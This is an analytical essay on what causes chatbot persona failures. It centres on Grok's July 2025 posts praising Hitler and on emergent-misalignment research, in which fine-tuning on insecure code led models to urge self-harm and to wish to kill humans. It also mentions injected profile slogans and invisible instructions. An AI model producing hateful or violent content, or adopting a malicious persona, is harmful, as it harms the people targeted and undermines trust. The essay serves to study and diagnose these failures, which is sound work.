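# Prompt changes and trained-in changes as explanations of chatbot persona failures

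## Three ways to change a chatbot's character

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to users, including its traits, its tone, the identity it claims and the values its answers appear to express. Companies work hard on that character, but it sometimes goes badly wrong. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had given the model the wrong instructions. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in The Hill's article *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'*.

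Researchers can produce something similar without changing the instructions. Some retrain a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, and get harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Others leave both the model and its instructions alone and add numbers to its internal calculations while it runs, along what they call a persona direction. These may be the same phenomenon as the Grok case, with several possible triggers, or different faults that look alike from outside. The difference affects how to repair them, because deleting a line of the instructions won't fix a fault in the model, and retraining is a slow and expensive way to correct a bad line.

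### What goes into a reply

A language model is a function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its output for a given text depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, but nothing typed into the chat changes them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw models into assistants, Lambert (2026) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the function again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

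Everything apart from the weights reaches the model as text. The system prompt is the text that the developer or operator places before the user's message to instruct the model. Lambert's example tells the model that it is a friendly chatbot who always answers in the style of a pirate; the user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins the two into one sequence, with special markers showing where each speaker's part begins and ends, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The system prompt is therefore text near the start of the sequence, and it has authority only because training has taught the model to treat text between those particular markers as instructions.

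Users seldom see the system prompt. OpenAI notes in its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, that it may insert system messages that even developers building on its models do not know about. The system prompt can also vary while the weights stay the same. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that its Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to it do not apply to customers who reach the model through the programming interface. Two people using the same model at the same time can therefore meet somewhat different characters.

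The rest of the input text, here called the context, consists of earlier turns of the conversation, posts in a thread that the bot has joined, documents, and retrieved text such as web search results. When a model calls a search tool, the software adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again, so the input contains both the web page and what the user wrote.

With $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $c$ for the context, $x$ for the user's new message and $y$ for the reply, the whole arrangement fits on one line:

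$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid s, c, x)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from", so the same inputs can give a decent reply one time and a vile one the next. Strictly speaking, a persona is a pattern across many draws and many messages, so a single screenshot is weak evidence about it.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible explanation for such patterns. A model that learns to predict huge quantities of human text has to learn to imitate the people and characters in it, and they compare it to an author with a large cast. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and users mostly interact with that one. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it helps explain how one set of weights could produce more than one character.

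One more term. Between the incoming text and the outgoing probabilities lie the activations, the internal values that the model computes while it processes a given text. Models do this in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Let $h$ stand for the activations at some middle layer. The early layers compute $h$ from the text, and the later layers compute the next-token probabilities from $h$:

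$$h = f_\theta(s, c, x, y_{<t}), \qquad p_\theta(y_t \mid s, c, x, y_{<t}) = g_\theta(h)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply generated so far. Unlike the weights, the activations are specific to one text and change when a word in it changes.

### The interventions

An operator who rewrites the system prompt changes $s$ to $s'$, so replies come from $p_\theta(y \mid s', c, x)$. The pirate is an example. The new input text changes $h$, but $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ stay the same.

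Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a chosen dataset, changes $\theta$ to $\theta'$, so replies come from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid s, c, x)$. Lambert illustrates this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the question of where to buy steroids. The original model declines in one flat sentence. A version fine-tuned to be sarcastic declines with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a version fine-tuned to be caring gently suggests healthier approaches. All three refuse, so fine-tuning changed the tone but not the decision. Fine-tuning can alter both the part of the computation that forms $h$ from the text and the part that turns $h$ into words.

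Steering works on the activations directly. The researcher picks a direction $v$, a list of numbers as long as the activation for one token, and at each step of generation replaces

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ tracks a trait, a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The text and the weights stay as they were.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape that each reply travels across. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. The comparison is good, but it can make the methods look more separate than they are. Like steering, a new prompt or a new set of weights takes effect through the model's activations, so it is at least possible that all three methods end up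 doing the same thing inside the model.

The context $c$ can also change to $c'$ without any action by the company. This fourth route matters a great deal for a bot that answers strangers in public. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced xAI's account of a clear example, separate from the Hitler posts. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The search put the meme in the context, which requires no change to the weights or the system prompt.

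OpenAI's specification for its models gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default, so a compliant model would ignore any instructions in them. OpenAI trains toward this specification but says its production models do not yet fully meet it. Even without authority, such text still shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next.

xAI repaired the surname fault by adding lines to the system prompt which told the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity. The trouble came in through $c$ and the remedy went in through $s$. Around the same time Grok 4 was also looking up Musk's opinions before it answered questions about its own. There too xAI changed the prompt, and, as The Decoder (2025) reported in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, added that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. The place where a patch works is thus poor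 evidence of where a fault began.

### Why "the cause" needs a baseline

Every reply depends on all of $\theta$, $s$, $c$ and $x$, so the question of which one produced it has no literal answer. A command to be blunt has no effect on a model whose weights never learned to follow commands, and a model that tends to imitate the tone of a thread can do so only when its context contains one.

xAI's own explanation of the July posts has this shape. In the statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, the company named particular instruction lines and said that they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones. On that account the new $s'$ did its damage partly by giving $c$ more influence. The weights limit what a prompt can do, too. The New York Times tested Grok's political answers through a run of updates, mostly prompt edits. According to The Decoder's *New York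 Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July, while on subjects such as abortion and discrimination Grok still leaned left.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put numbers on how such influences combine. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say various statements, some typical of a psychopath or a narcissist, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They varied two things: how many example answers in that persona came earlier in the conversation (up to 128), and how strongly they steered the activations towards it. A short formula predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.98 on data held back from the fitting. In the notation used here, with $N$ examples and steering strength $\alpha$,

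$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are constants fitted to the data. The term $b$ is the model's starting inclination, before any examples or steering. The contributions simply add, but they add on a logarithmic scale, and the conversion back to probability follows an S-shaped curve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's starting inclination toward a persona is −5 and the examples contribute 4. The total is −1, and the persona appears about 27% of the time. Adding 2 by steering raises that to 73%. Without the examples, the same steering raises the rate from under 1% to about 5%, which a casual tester might never notice. In the 73% case, the steering caused the bad answers if we compare with the same conversation unsteered, and the examples caused them if we compare with the same steering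 in an empty conversation. The starting inclination matters too, since a model that began at −9 would show the persona only about 5% of the time even with both the examples and the steering.

I would not lean on the formula too hard.

The models were small (seven to nine billion weights), most of the tests were yes-or-no questions, and steering had no clear effect in one additional model. Bigelow and colleagues also held the weights fixed, so their experiment does not test the natural guess that fine-tuning would act by raising $b$.

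J. L. Mackie, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, took a cause to be what makes the difference in relation to some background. Explanations of persona failures need to state that background each time. A failure is instruction-induced if it appears when the instructions change but the weights don't, and weight-level if it appears when the weights change but the instructions don't. When xAI blamed its prompt, it was implicitly comparing the model with the same model under the previous prompt. That claim can be true even if a different model would not have failed under the new prompt.

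Two cases fall outside these definitions. In one, the failure occurs only when the new prompt and the new weights are combined. In the other, either is enough to cause the failure, so restoring the old prompt alone doesn't fix it. Only a tester who can run all four combinations of old and new prompts and weights can tell these cases apart.

### Three tests of sameness

"The same phenomenon" has at least three meanings, and two failures may fit one but not another.

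The output test is whether the two failures produce the same replies. In symbols, $p_\theta(y \mid s', c, x)$ should be close to $p_{\theta'}(y \mid s, c, x)$ across a wide range of messages and contexts. A match on a narrow set of questions is weak evidence, because a prompted bigot and a trained one may match on fifty questions about politics but differ on a request for computer code.

The mechanism test asks whether the two failures shift the model's activations in the same way, and whether that shift produces the behaviour, so that cancelling it cancels the bad replies. Marks and colleagues think both are often true, and they take this as a sign that training works rather like prompting, by making some characters more likely than others. But the match may be only partial, since two interventions might shift activations in the same direction and still differ in where and when they do so.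 Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt intervenes strongly on some tokens and barely affects others, and that popular steering methods do not reproduce this pattern.

The removal test is based on what makes the behaviour stop. An instruction-induced failure should stop when the operator restores the old prompt, provided that the tester starts a new conversation, because bad replies left in the context may keep the persona going. A weight-level failure should survive that and end only when someone changes the weights again or counteracts them. The test doesn't depend on how long a failure lasts. A bad system prompt can stay at the top of every conversation for months, and users can't delete it. Trained-in changes aren't necessarily permanent. Ostermann and colleagues rate full fine-tuning as hard to reverse but fine-tuning through small add-on modules as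 easy to reverse, and a company that has kept the old weights can load them again.

Two cars drifting left on the same stretch of motorway show how the tests can give different results. One is in a steady crosswind and the other has a bent steering arm, but the drift looks identical from the car behind. When the road enters a cutting and the wind drops, only the first car straightens out.

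## What happened to Grok in July 2025 and what xAI's explanation shows

xAI's case against its own prompt rests on a removal test. The company said that it took lines out of Grok's instructions, found the ones that mattered, deleted the text that contained them and reran the conversations that had gone wrong. That is decent evidence. But xAI published no figures with it, and it changed several other things about Grok in the same fortnight, so the dates need some care.

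### Two weeks in July

People mainly use Grok by chatting with it privately, in an app or in a tab on X, or by tagging @grok in a public post to get a public reply. The July failure happened in the public replies, where the model's input includes the post it is answering and the surrounding thread.

In June 2025 a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier. Musk agreed, accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, as The Decoder recounts. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company edited Grok's public system prompt on GitHub. It added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false,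 offensive things on X?* (2025).

Users noticed a change in Grok's answers before its worst posts appeared. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In another thread that weekend, Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and that critics blame them for progressive content that some people find subversive. Grok had previously answered a question on the same subject by criticising antisemitic myths about Jewish control, according to NBC News reporting cited in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*.

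According to xAI, a change to code upstream of @grok began adding a block of old, discarded instructions to the model's prompt at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. It was then 8 AM in Poland, and Polish users saw some of the first results. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contrasts a neutral reply from the day before with an obscene one about the politician Roman Giertych.

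Around 8 AM Pacific, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children. When users tagged Grok, it pointed out the surname and added "every damn time", a far-right catchphrase that blames Jews for whatever has gone wrong. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Over the next few hours it denied the Holocaust, called itself MechaHitler and wrote rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok praised Hitler when users baited it, but called him a genocidal monster when they followed up.

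xAI switched off @grok's text replies at 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the code change. It also took the "politically incorrect" line out of the public prompt, a step that *Grok halts text posts after going off rails* (2025) mentions alongside the shutdown. A new model, Grok 4, launched on 9 July. The company's apology and technical explanation came on 12 July.

### The lines that xAI blamed

*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reprints xAI's explanation and the whole discarded block of instructions. Most of the block's eleven lines are routine, such as those telling Grok not to post links, to reply in the language of the post, and not to promise users that it will take some action. One line calls Grok "maximally based", where "based" is internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology. No line mentions Jews, Hitler or race.

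xAI ran ablations, which means that it removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the bad replies stopped. It identified three lines as the cause. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third instructed Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already said. The "maximally based" line, which a reader might have suspected, isn't on the list.

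xAI described the effects of the three lines mostly as a group. The wish to be engaging, it said, led the bot to set aside its core values for some requests and give unethical opinions to hold the user's interest. The lines also made Grok reinforce whatever leaning users had already brought into the thread, hate speech included. xAI singled out the instruction on tone, which it said made the bot put matching earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

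That instruction doesn't mention politics. It tells the model to match the tone of the context, so it gives cheerful replies to a cheerful post and vile ones in a thread full of neo-Nazis. A tester who tried the new prompt on polite questions could easily have missed the fault. The effect also compounds, because each reply Grok posts becomes part of the thread that its next reply has to match. 80,000 Hours suggests that if Grok was also searching X for live material while it wrote, it may have found its own viral Hitler posts and used them as a guide. xAI has not confirmed this.

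Matching the tone of a thread can't explain all of Grok's posts, though. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, and KnowTechie reported the historian Angus Johnston's objection that Grok had started some of the hateful content itself. In the Steinberg thread, for example, the hateful post was about white children, so a bot that merely copied its tone would have been hostile, but not necessarily to Jews. The catchphrase about surnames must have come from the training data, other posts in the thread or something the bot retrieved.

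Screenshots can't show whether Grok's replies were spontaneous. In *No, Grok, No*, a newsletter post from 9 July, Mowshowitz pointed out that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

### The line that xAI deleted first

xAI removed one line from Grok's public prompt on 8 July and blamed three different lines on 12 July. They are easy to confuse because the removed line let Grok be politically incorrect, while one of the blamed lines let it offend people who are politically correct. However, the removed line and the blamed lines reached the model by different routes. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the blamed wording about offending people appears nowhere in the prompt history that xAI had published.

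There is an innocent explanation. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI had not yet found the discarded block when it shut the bot down, though it had found it by 10 July. Engineers in a hurry would naturally delete the most suspicious line they could see. And if the block came in through upstream code, as xAI said, it would not appear in the published file. It also means that for 16 hours the public prompt was not the prompt the model received, and outsiders have only xAI's word for what the unpublished part contained.

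According to The Decoder, on 15 July xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers, and nothing on the scale of 8 July followed. The deleted line was therefore probably not enough on its own to cause the earlier failure, which gives xAI's version some support. However, xAI launched a new model between the two dates, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The discarded block cannot have caused the weekend replies, because Grok was already writing about Jewish executives and Hollywood before 11 PM on 7 July. xAI's explanation of 12 July doesn't mention these replies. Either the public edits or some change to the model had already partly changed the persona. Mowshowitz quotes an observer, Wyatt Walls, who pointed out that a larger public edit two days earlier had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. If so, when Grok was instructed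 on 8 July to imitate X posts, its prompt no longer told it to be cautious about them.

Mowshowitz doubted that the "politically incorrect" line could have caused this, and was very confident that adding it to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. Lacking a better explanation, he presumed that xAI had fine-tuned the model, and mentioned emergent misalignment as one way that could go wrong. He wrote this three days before xAI revealed the other instructions, which weakens his argument considerably. But giving the same text to a model with different weights is the right comparison.

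### The prompt or the foundation model

xAI and its owner gave several explanations that week. On 8 July the company's first statement, which Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), promised a filter for hate speech and talked about training. Thanks to its users, xAI said, it could quickly find where training needed improvement and update the model. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Later he blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Then came the statement of 12 July, which called the cause independent of the underlying language model.

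Musk undercut xAI's explanation the same day. According to 80,000 Hours, a few hours after @grok came back, he announced that he was giving up on fixing the problem with a better system prompt. Several hours of trying had not produced a bot that avoided both MechaHitler and the "woke" persona he disliked. He blamed the foundation model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, and the garbage in its training data. He had already complained in June that any foundation model trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage, and had proposed using Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge and then retraining on the result.

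These two accounts can both be right. xAI found that one set of instructions made the bot much worse than another, while Musk tried many sets and found none that gave him the character he wanted. A model might praise Hitler only when given a bad prompt and still be one that no prompt can turn into a reliable, moderately right-wing commentator.

The broad reading of "independent", that the weights had nothing to do with the trouble, doesn't follow from xAI's evidence, and it can't be true of any reply a language model writes. The word could also mean that nobody had changed the weights when the trouble began, which is a plausible factual claim.

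Even the first claim is not fully established. Apart from the ablations, the best evidence for it is that Grok's other users saw nothing wrong. xAI said that the failure affected no other service running on its models, and Mowshowitz, relying on reports available on 9 July, also found that only the public Grok had failed. If the private and public versions ran on the same weights, the private one is a useful control. But 80,000 Hours reports "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model behind @grok over the weekend. In that case, the weights had also changed, only a couple of days before the instructions did, and the private Grok was perhaps a different model.

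The timing still favours the prompt as the explanation, because the obscene Polish replies began on the morning the discarded block went live. But the Hollywood remarks fit a model change that weekend and the weekend's prompt edits equally well. Nobody outside xAI can rule out a third possibility, that the failure required both a new model and a bad prompt.

Grok's inconsistency is further, but weak, evidence for a prompt change. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous commentator, Roon, who argued that prompting a model against its trained outlook gives you "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". A bot that admires Hitler in one post and condemns him in the next fits that description. However, Mowshowitz also describes emergent misalignment as making a fine-tuned model give evil answers only some of the time, so a trained-in fault could look much the same in a handful of posts.

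### The New York Times replay

The closest thing to an outside experiment came from The New York Times, in the article "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image". The newspaper examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025), which interviewed Times technology reporter Kate Conger. Reporters used Grok's programming interface, which lets customers supply their own instructions, to give it the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They asked it the same 41 political questions under each prompt. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago.

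Grok's answers changed with its prompts. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. The Decoder, which reported these examples, links the change to new instructions on 11 July that told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

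By 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers had moved right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage reprinted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So roughly fourteen answers moved opposite to the direction Musk wanted. In the first update after the MechaHitler episode, the answers moved sharply left, and xAI reversed that within days, as heise online reported in *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

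These results are good evidence that a prompt can change a chatbot's apparent politics without retraining. They also show that an instruction controls the outcome only loosely. The effect of telling a model to be sceptical of the media depends on what it has learned about each subject, so the same instruction may affect its answers on discrimination quite differently from its answers on taxes. The Times took the mixed result as a sign of the limits on what Musk could do through prompts, which is close to Musk's own complaint.

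It is unclear how much the replay explains about the failure on 8 July. The reporters asked survey questions, without the hostile threads that xAI considered essential to the failure. The block of discarded instructions was never in the published prompt history, so a replay of that history omits it. Grok 4 arrived on 9 July, in the middle of the period. If the reporters ran every prompt on one model, they isolated the effect of the prompts but did not recreate what users had seen. If they switched models when xAI did, the shift between 8 and 11 July combines the effects of new instructions and new weights.

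The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok was a deliberate editorial choice. That seems fair for the political slant, but the test is weaker evidence about the Nazi posts, because a model can be neutral by default and still be unusually easy to push into extreme answers.

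### Earlier and later failures

xAI had blamed its prompt before. In February 2025 Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. xAI added an instruction to stop this, and users got around it with a little prodding, according to 80,000 Hours. Two days later someone at xAI added another line, which told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted it because the prompt was open to inspection. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company had reverted it at once, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time.

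In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things such as baseball. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and The Decoder reports that a staff member acted alone. xAI then started publishing its prompts on GitHub.

In both of these cases, the bad behaviour roughly matched the instruction. A line about misinformation sources affected answers about misinformation, and a line about South Africa led Grok to bring up South Africa, even where it was absurd to do so. Anyone who read the prompt could see the cause. In July, however, eleven lines about tone, links and plain speaking were followed by Holocaust denial, sexual violence and abuse of Polish politicians, a range that no reader of those lines would have predicted. In this respect, the July failure looks more like emergent misalignment than like the earlier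 prompt incidents.

The persona also persisted after xAI deleted the prompt instructions. In the surname episode that Willison described, a newly released model repeated a joke from posts the earlier bot had written.

The explanations for later incidents are less detailed. In November 2025 Grok started praising Musk extravagantly and ranked him above Isaac Newton, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*. Users did goad Grok, but the flattery appeared within days of the release of a new model, Grok 4.1, so the model's weights may also be a cause. In March 2026 X's safety teams began investigating racist posts that Grok had written at users' request, according to a Sky News report relayed by StartupCafe's *Platforma X (Twitter) investighează postări rasiste şi ofensatoare*.

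In August 2026 users put slogans in their X profiles, including a call to assassinate Musk, and asked Grok to repeat the profiles word for word, which it did. Grok then blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", and xAI made no formal statement, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. A chatbot's account of its own failure is close to worthless as evidence, because the model has no access to the code around it or to the history of its prompts. This was hardly a persona failure anyway, since Grok was repeating the slogans on request rather than adopting them.

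### What an ablation can prove

Take a fixed set of threads and let $r(s, \theta)$ be the share of Grok's replies to them that are hateful, given system prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$. Write $s'$ for the bad prompt and $s' \setminus \ell$ for the same prompt without line $\ell$. An ablation that finds a culprit has found that

$$r(s' \setminus \ell,\ \theta) \ll r(s',\ \theta)$$

Deleting the line makes most of the hateful replies go away. With the other lines, the threads and the weights held fixed, the line was therefore necessary for the failure, or at least most of it. This causal finding is useful to an operator who needs to stop the replies quickly.

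xAI didn't report $r$ for any version of the prompt, and its list of three lines could mean several things. Perhaps deleting any one of them cured the bot. Perhaps each deletion helped a little and only removing all three was enough. The company's repair doesn't help to tell these apart, because xAI deleted the whole block, and by then it had also taken the "politically incorrect" line out of the public prompt. It checked the repair by simulating the threads that had set off the bad replies. Those are sensible threads to test, but a thread like the Hollywood one, which went wrong before the block was live, needed some other cause.

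An example with invented numbers illustrates what else can go wrong. It assumes that influences add up on a logarithmic scale, as Bigelow and colleagues found for example answers and steering. Nobody has shown that lines of a prompt follow this rule. Suppose that Grok's starting inclination toward a hateful reply is −7 on this scale, a nasty thread adds 3, and each of the three lines adds 2. The total is 2, and about 88% of replies are hateful. Deleting one line lowers the rate to 50%, and deleting all three lowers it to about 2%. The ablation has worked, and the engineers are right to blame the lines.

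If the thread is nastier and adds 7, almost every reply is hateful with all three lines in place, and 98% are still hateful with any one line deleted. An engineer who tested the lines one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they make a large difference. The same test could miss an instruction such as "maximally based" if a neighbouring line had the same effect. A line's absence from xAI's list is therefore weaker evidence that it was harmless than its presence is that it contributed.

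The weights affect the outcome by setting the model's starting inclination. If a different model that starts at −12 receives the original thread and the same three lines, it writes a hateful reply about 5% of the time. How often the lines lead to hateful replies therefore depends on the model's earlier training. Deleting lines from Grok's prompt can't reveal this, because every such test uses Grok's weights.

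Someone outside xAI could roughly test how much Grok's weights contributed to the failure. The eleven lines are public, and so are copies of some of the threads. Anyone with access to other companies' models can put the lines in the system prompt, paste in a thread and count the hateful replies. If the other models' replies stayed civil, Grok's weights would have had a large share in the failure. If those models also praised Hitler, the weakness would be common to other chatbots.

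## How training changes a persona, in the laboratory and in released products

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had fine-tuned it and damaged its character far more widely than intended. This was plausible because researchers had already done the same to other models, at first by accident.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026 as "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker send commands to a database through a web form. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reused the dataset in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*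 and point out that the code has no comments about its flaws. The examples also don't state any harmful intention.

For a request $x$ and its insecure code $y$, training computes a loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, which makes that code more probable. Every adjustment concerns programming.

The team then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to the summary in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told some users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. When invited to make a wish, it wished in one reply that it could kill humans who are dangerous to it, as quoted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025).

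A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, decency) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. On a wider set of 48 questions, registered in advance, the figure was 6%, which is the fairer guide to the model's general behaviour. Rates also differ a lot between models. Drake and Eberstadt give about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and 4.7% for an open coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

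In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that these models gave misaligned answers to harmless questions but saw no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests, so the models are not simply jailbroken (stripped of their refusals). They also found that the results can be fragile. Training on about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and even protect it against further bad training. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, bad training misaligned the model again.

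### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a course on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code can't be the whole explanation. Giordani notes that the answers in the two datasets are identical and only the user's framing differs. In the loss formula, $y$ stays the same and $x$ changes.

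Domingues and colleagues ran the opposite kind of control, keeping the requests in twelve datasets but replacing the bad answers with good ones. The resulting models showed almost no misalignment. Misalignment therefore requires training on bad answers given to people who hadn't asked for them, not just fine-tuning on the same subject.

The educational control is less solid in smaller models, though. Nadaf tested it on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, using a margin that compares a bad and a good prepared answer to each of a set of unrelated questions $q$:

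$$M(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}_q \left[ \log p_\theta(\text{bad answer} \mid q) - \log p_\theta(\text{good answer} \mid q) \right]$$

The gradient of $M$ shows how much any small change to the weights would raise it. Nadaf applied this to the first training step on each dataset. The step on insecure code raised the margin more than the step on educational code in 69% of 75 groups of questions. So the framing matters from the start, but only slightly, because the difference was about 7% of the effect shared by both datasets.

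After 375 steps, the difference had not yet appeared in the models' actual answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the expected order.

Giordani's measurements on a larger Qwen model appear to show a stronger effect, with gradients from the two datasets often unrelated or even opposed. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing them, which removes what the datasets share and makes the remaining gradients look more opposed. The two results are probably compatible. The framing of a request shifts what the model learns, but in a 14-billion-weight model the shift is too small to show in conversation.

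### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers have offered four main explanations, and nobody has yet tested them all against each other on the same models and data. Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the question remains open. It is hard to settle partly because the explanations address different questions. Two concern why training on code should affect anything else, and the other two concern what has changed in the model afterwards.

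On the inference account, the model learns what kind of author it is supposed to be. Marks and colleagues put it as a question about each training example: what sort of character would say $y$ in response to $x$? Training makes the assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule shows why the request matters so much:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{careful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{careful})}$$

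Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one (the number is invented) to answer an ordinary request with a security hole. Each such training example then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten. If the user asked for the hole, both programmers would supply it, so the last fraction in the formula is about one and the odds don't change. The formula therefore predicts the result of the educational control, whether or not the model does this calculation.

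This explanation also fits some odder results. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers to school mathematics problems. The model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong answers, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurd ones. A nonsensical solution from someone who plainly knows better suggests a liar rather than someone who made an honest slip in arithmetic.

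The researchers then taught the model false versions of twelve recent news events, using two datasets for each. One came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other described a world in which it was true. For eleven of the twelve events, the second dataset caused less misalignment. Misalignment was worse when the model's internal representations still favoured the true fact after training. This fits the idea that the model learned "I say things I don't believe", though the researchers call it internal inconsistency.

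The rival account treats broad changes in behaviour as a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whichever weights lower the loss most easily, and some of those weights also govern unrelated behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Soligo and colleagues argue that behaving badly in general is an easier solution for the optimiser than behaving badly in one area.

Drake and Eberstadt provide the best evidence that ease of learning matters. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code, using either LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank, while full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In a separate series of LoRA runs, the rate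 fell steadily as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the models got better, though unevenly, at writing insecure code.

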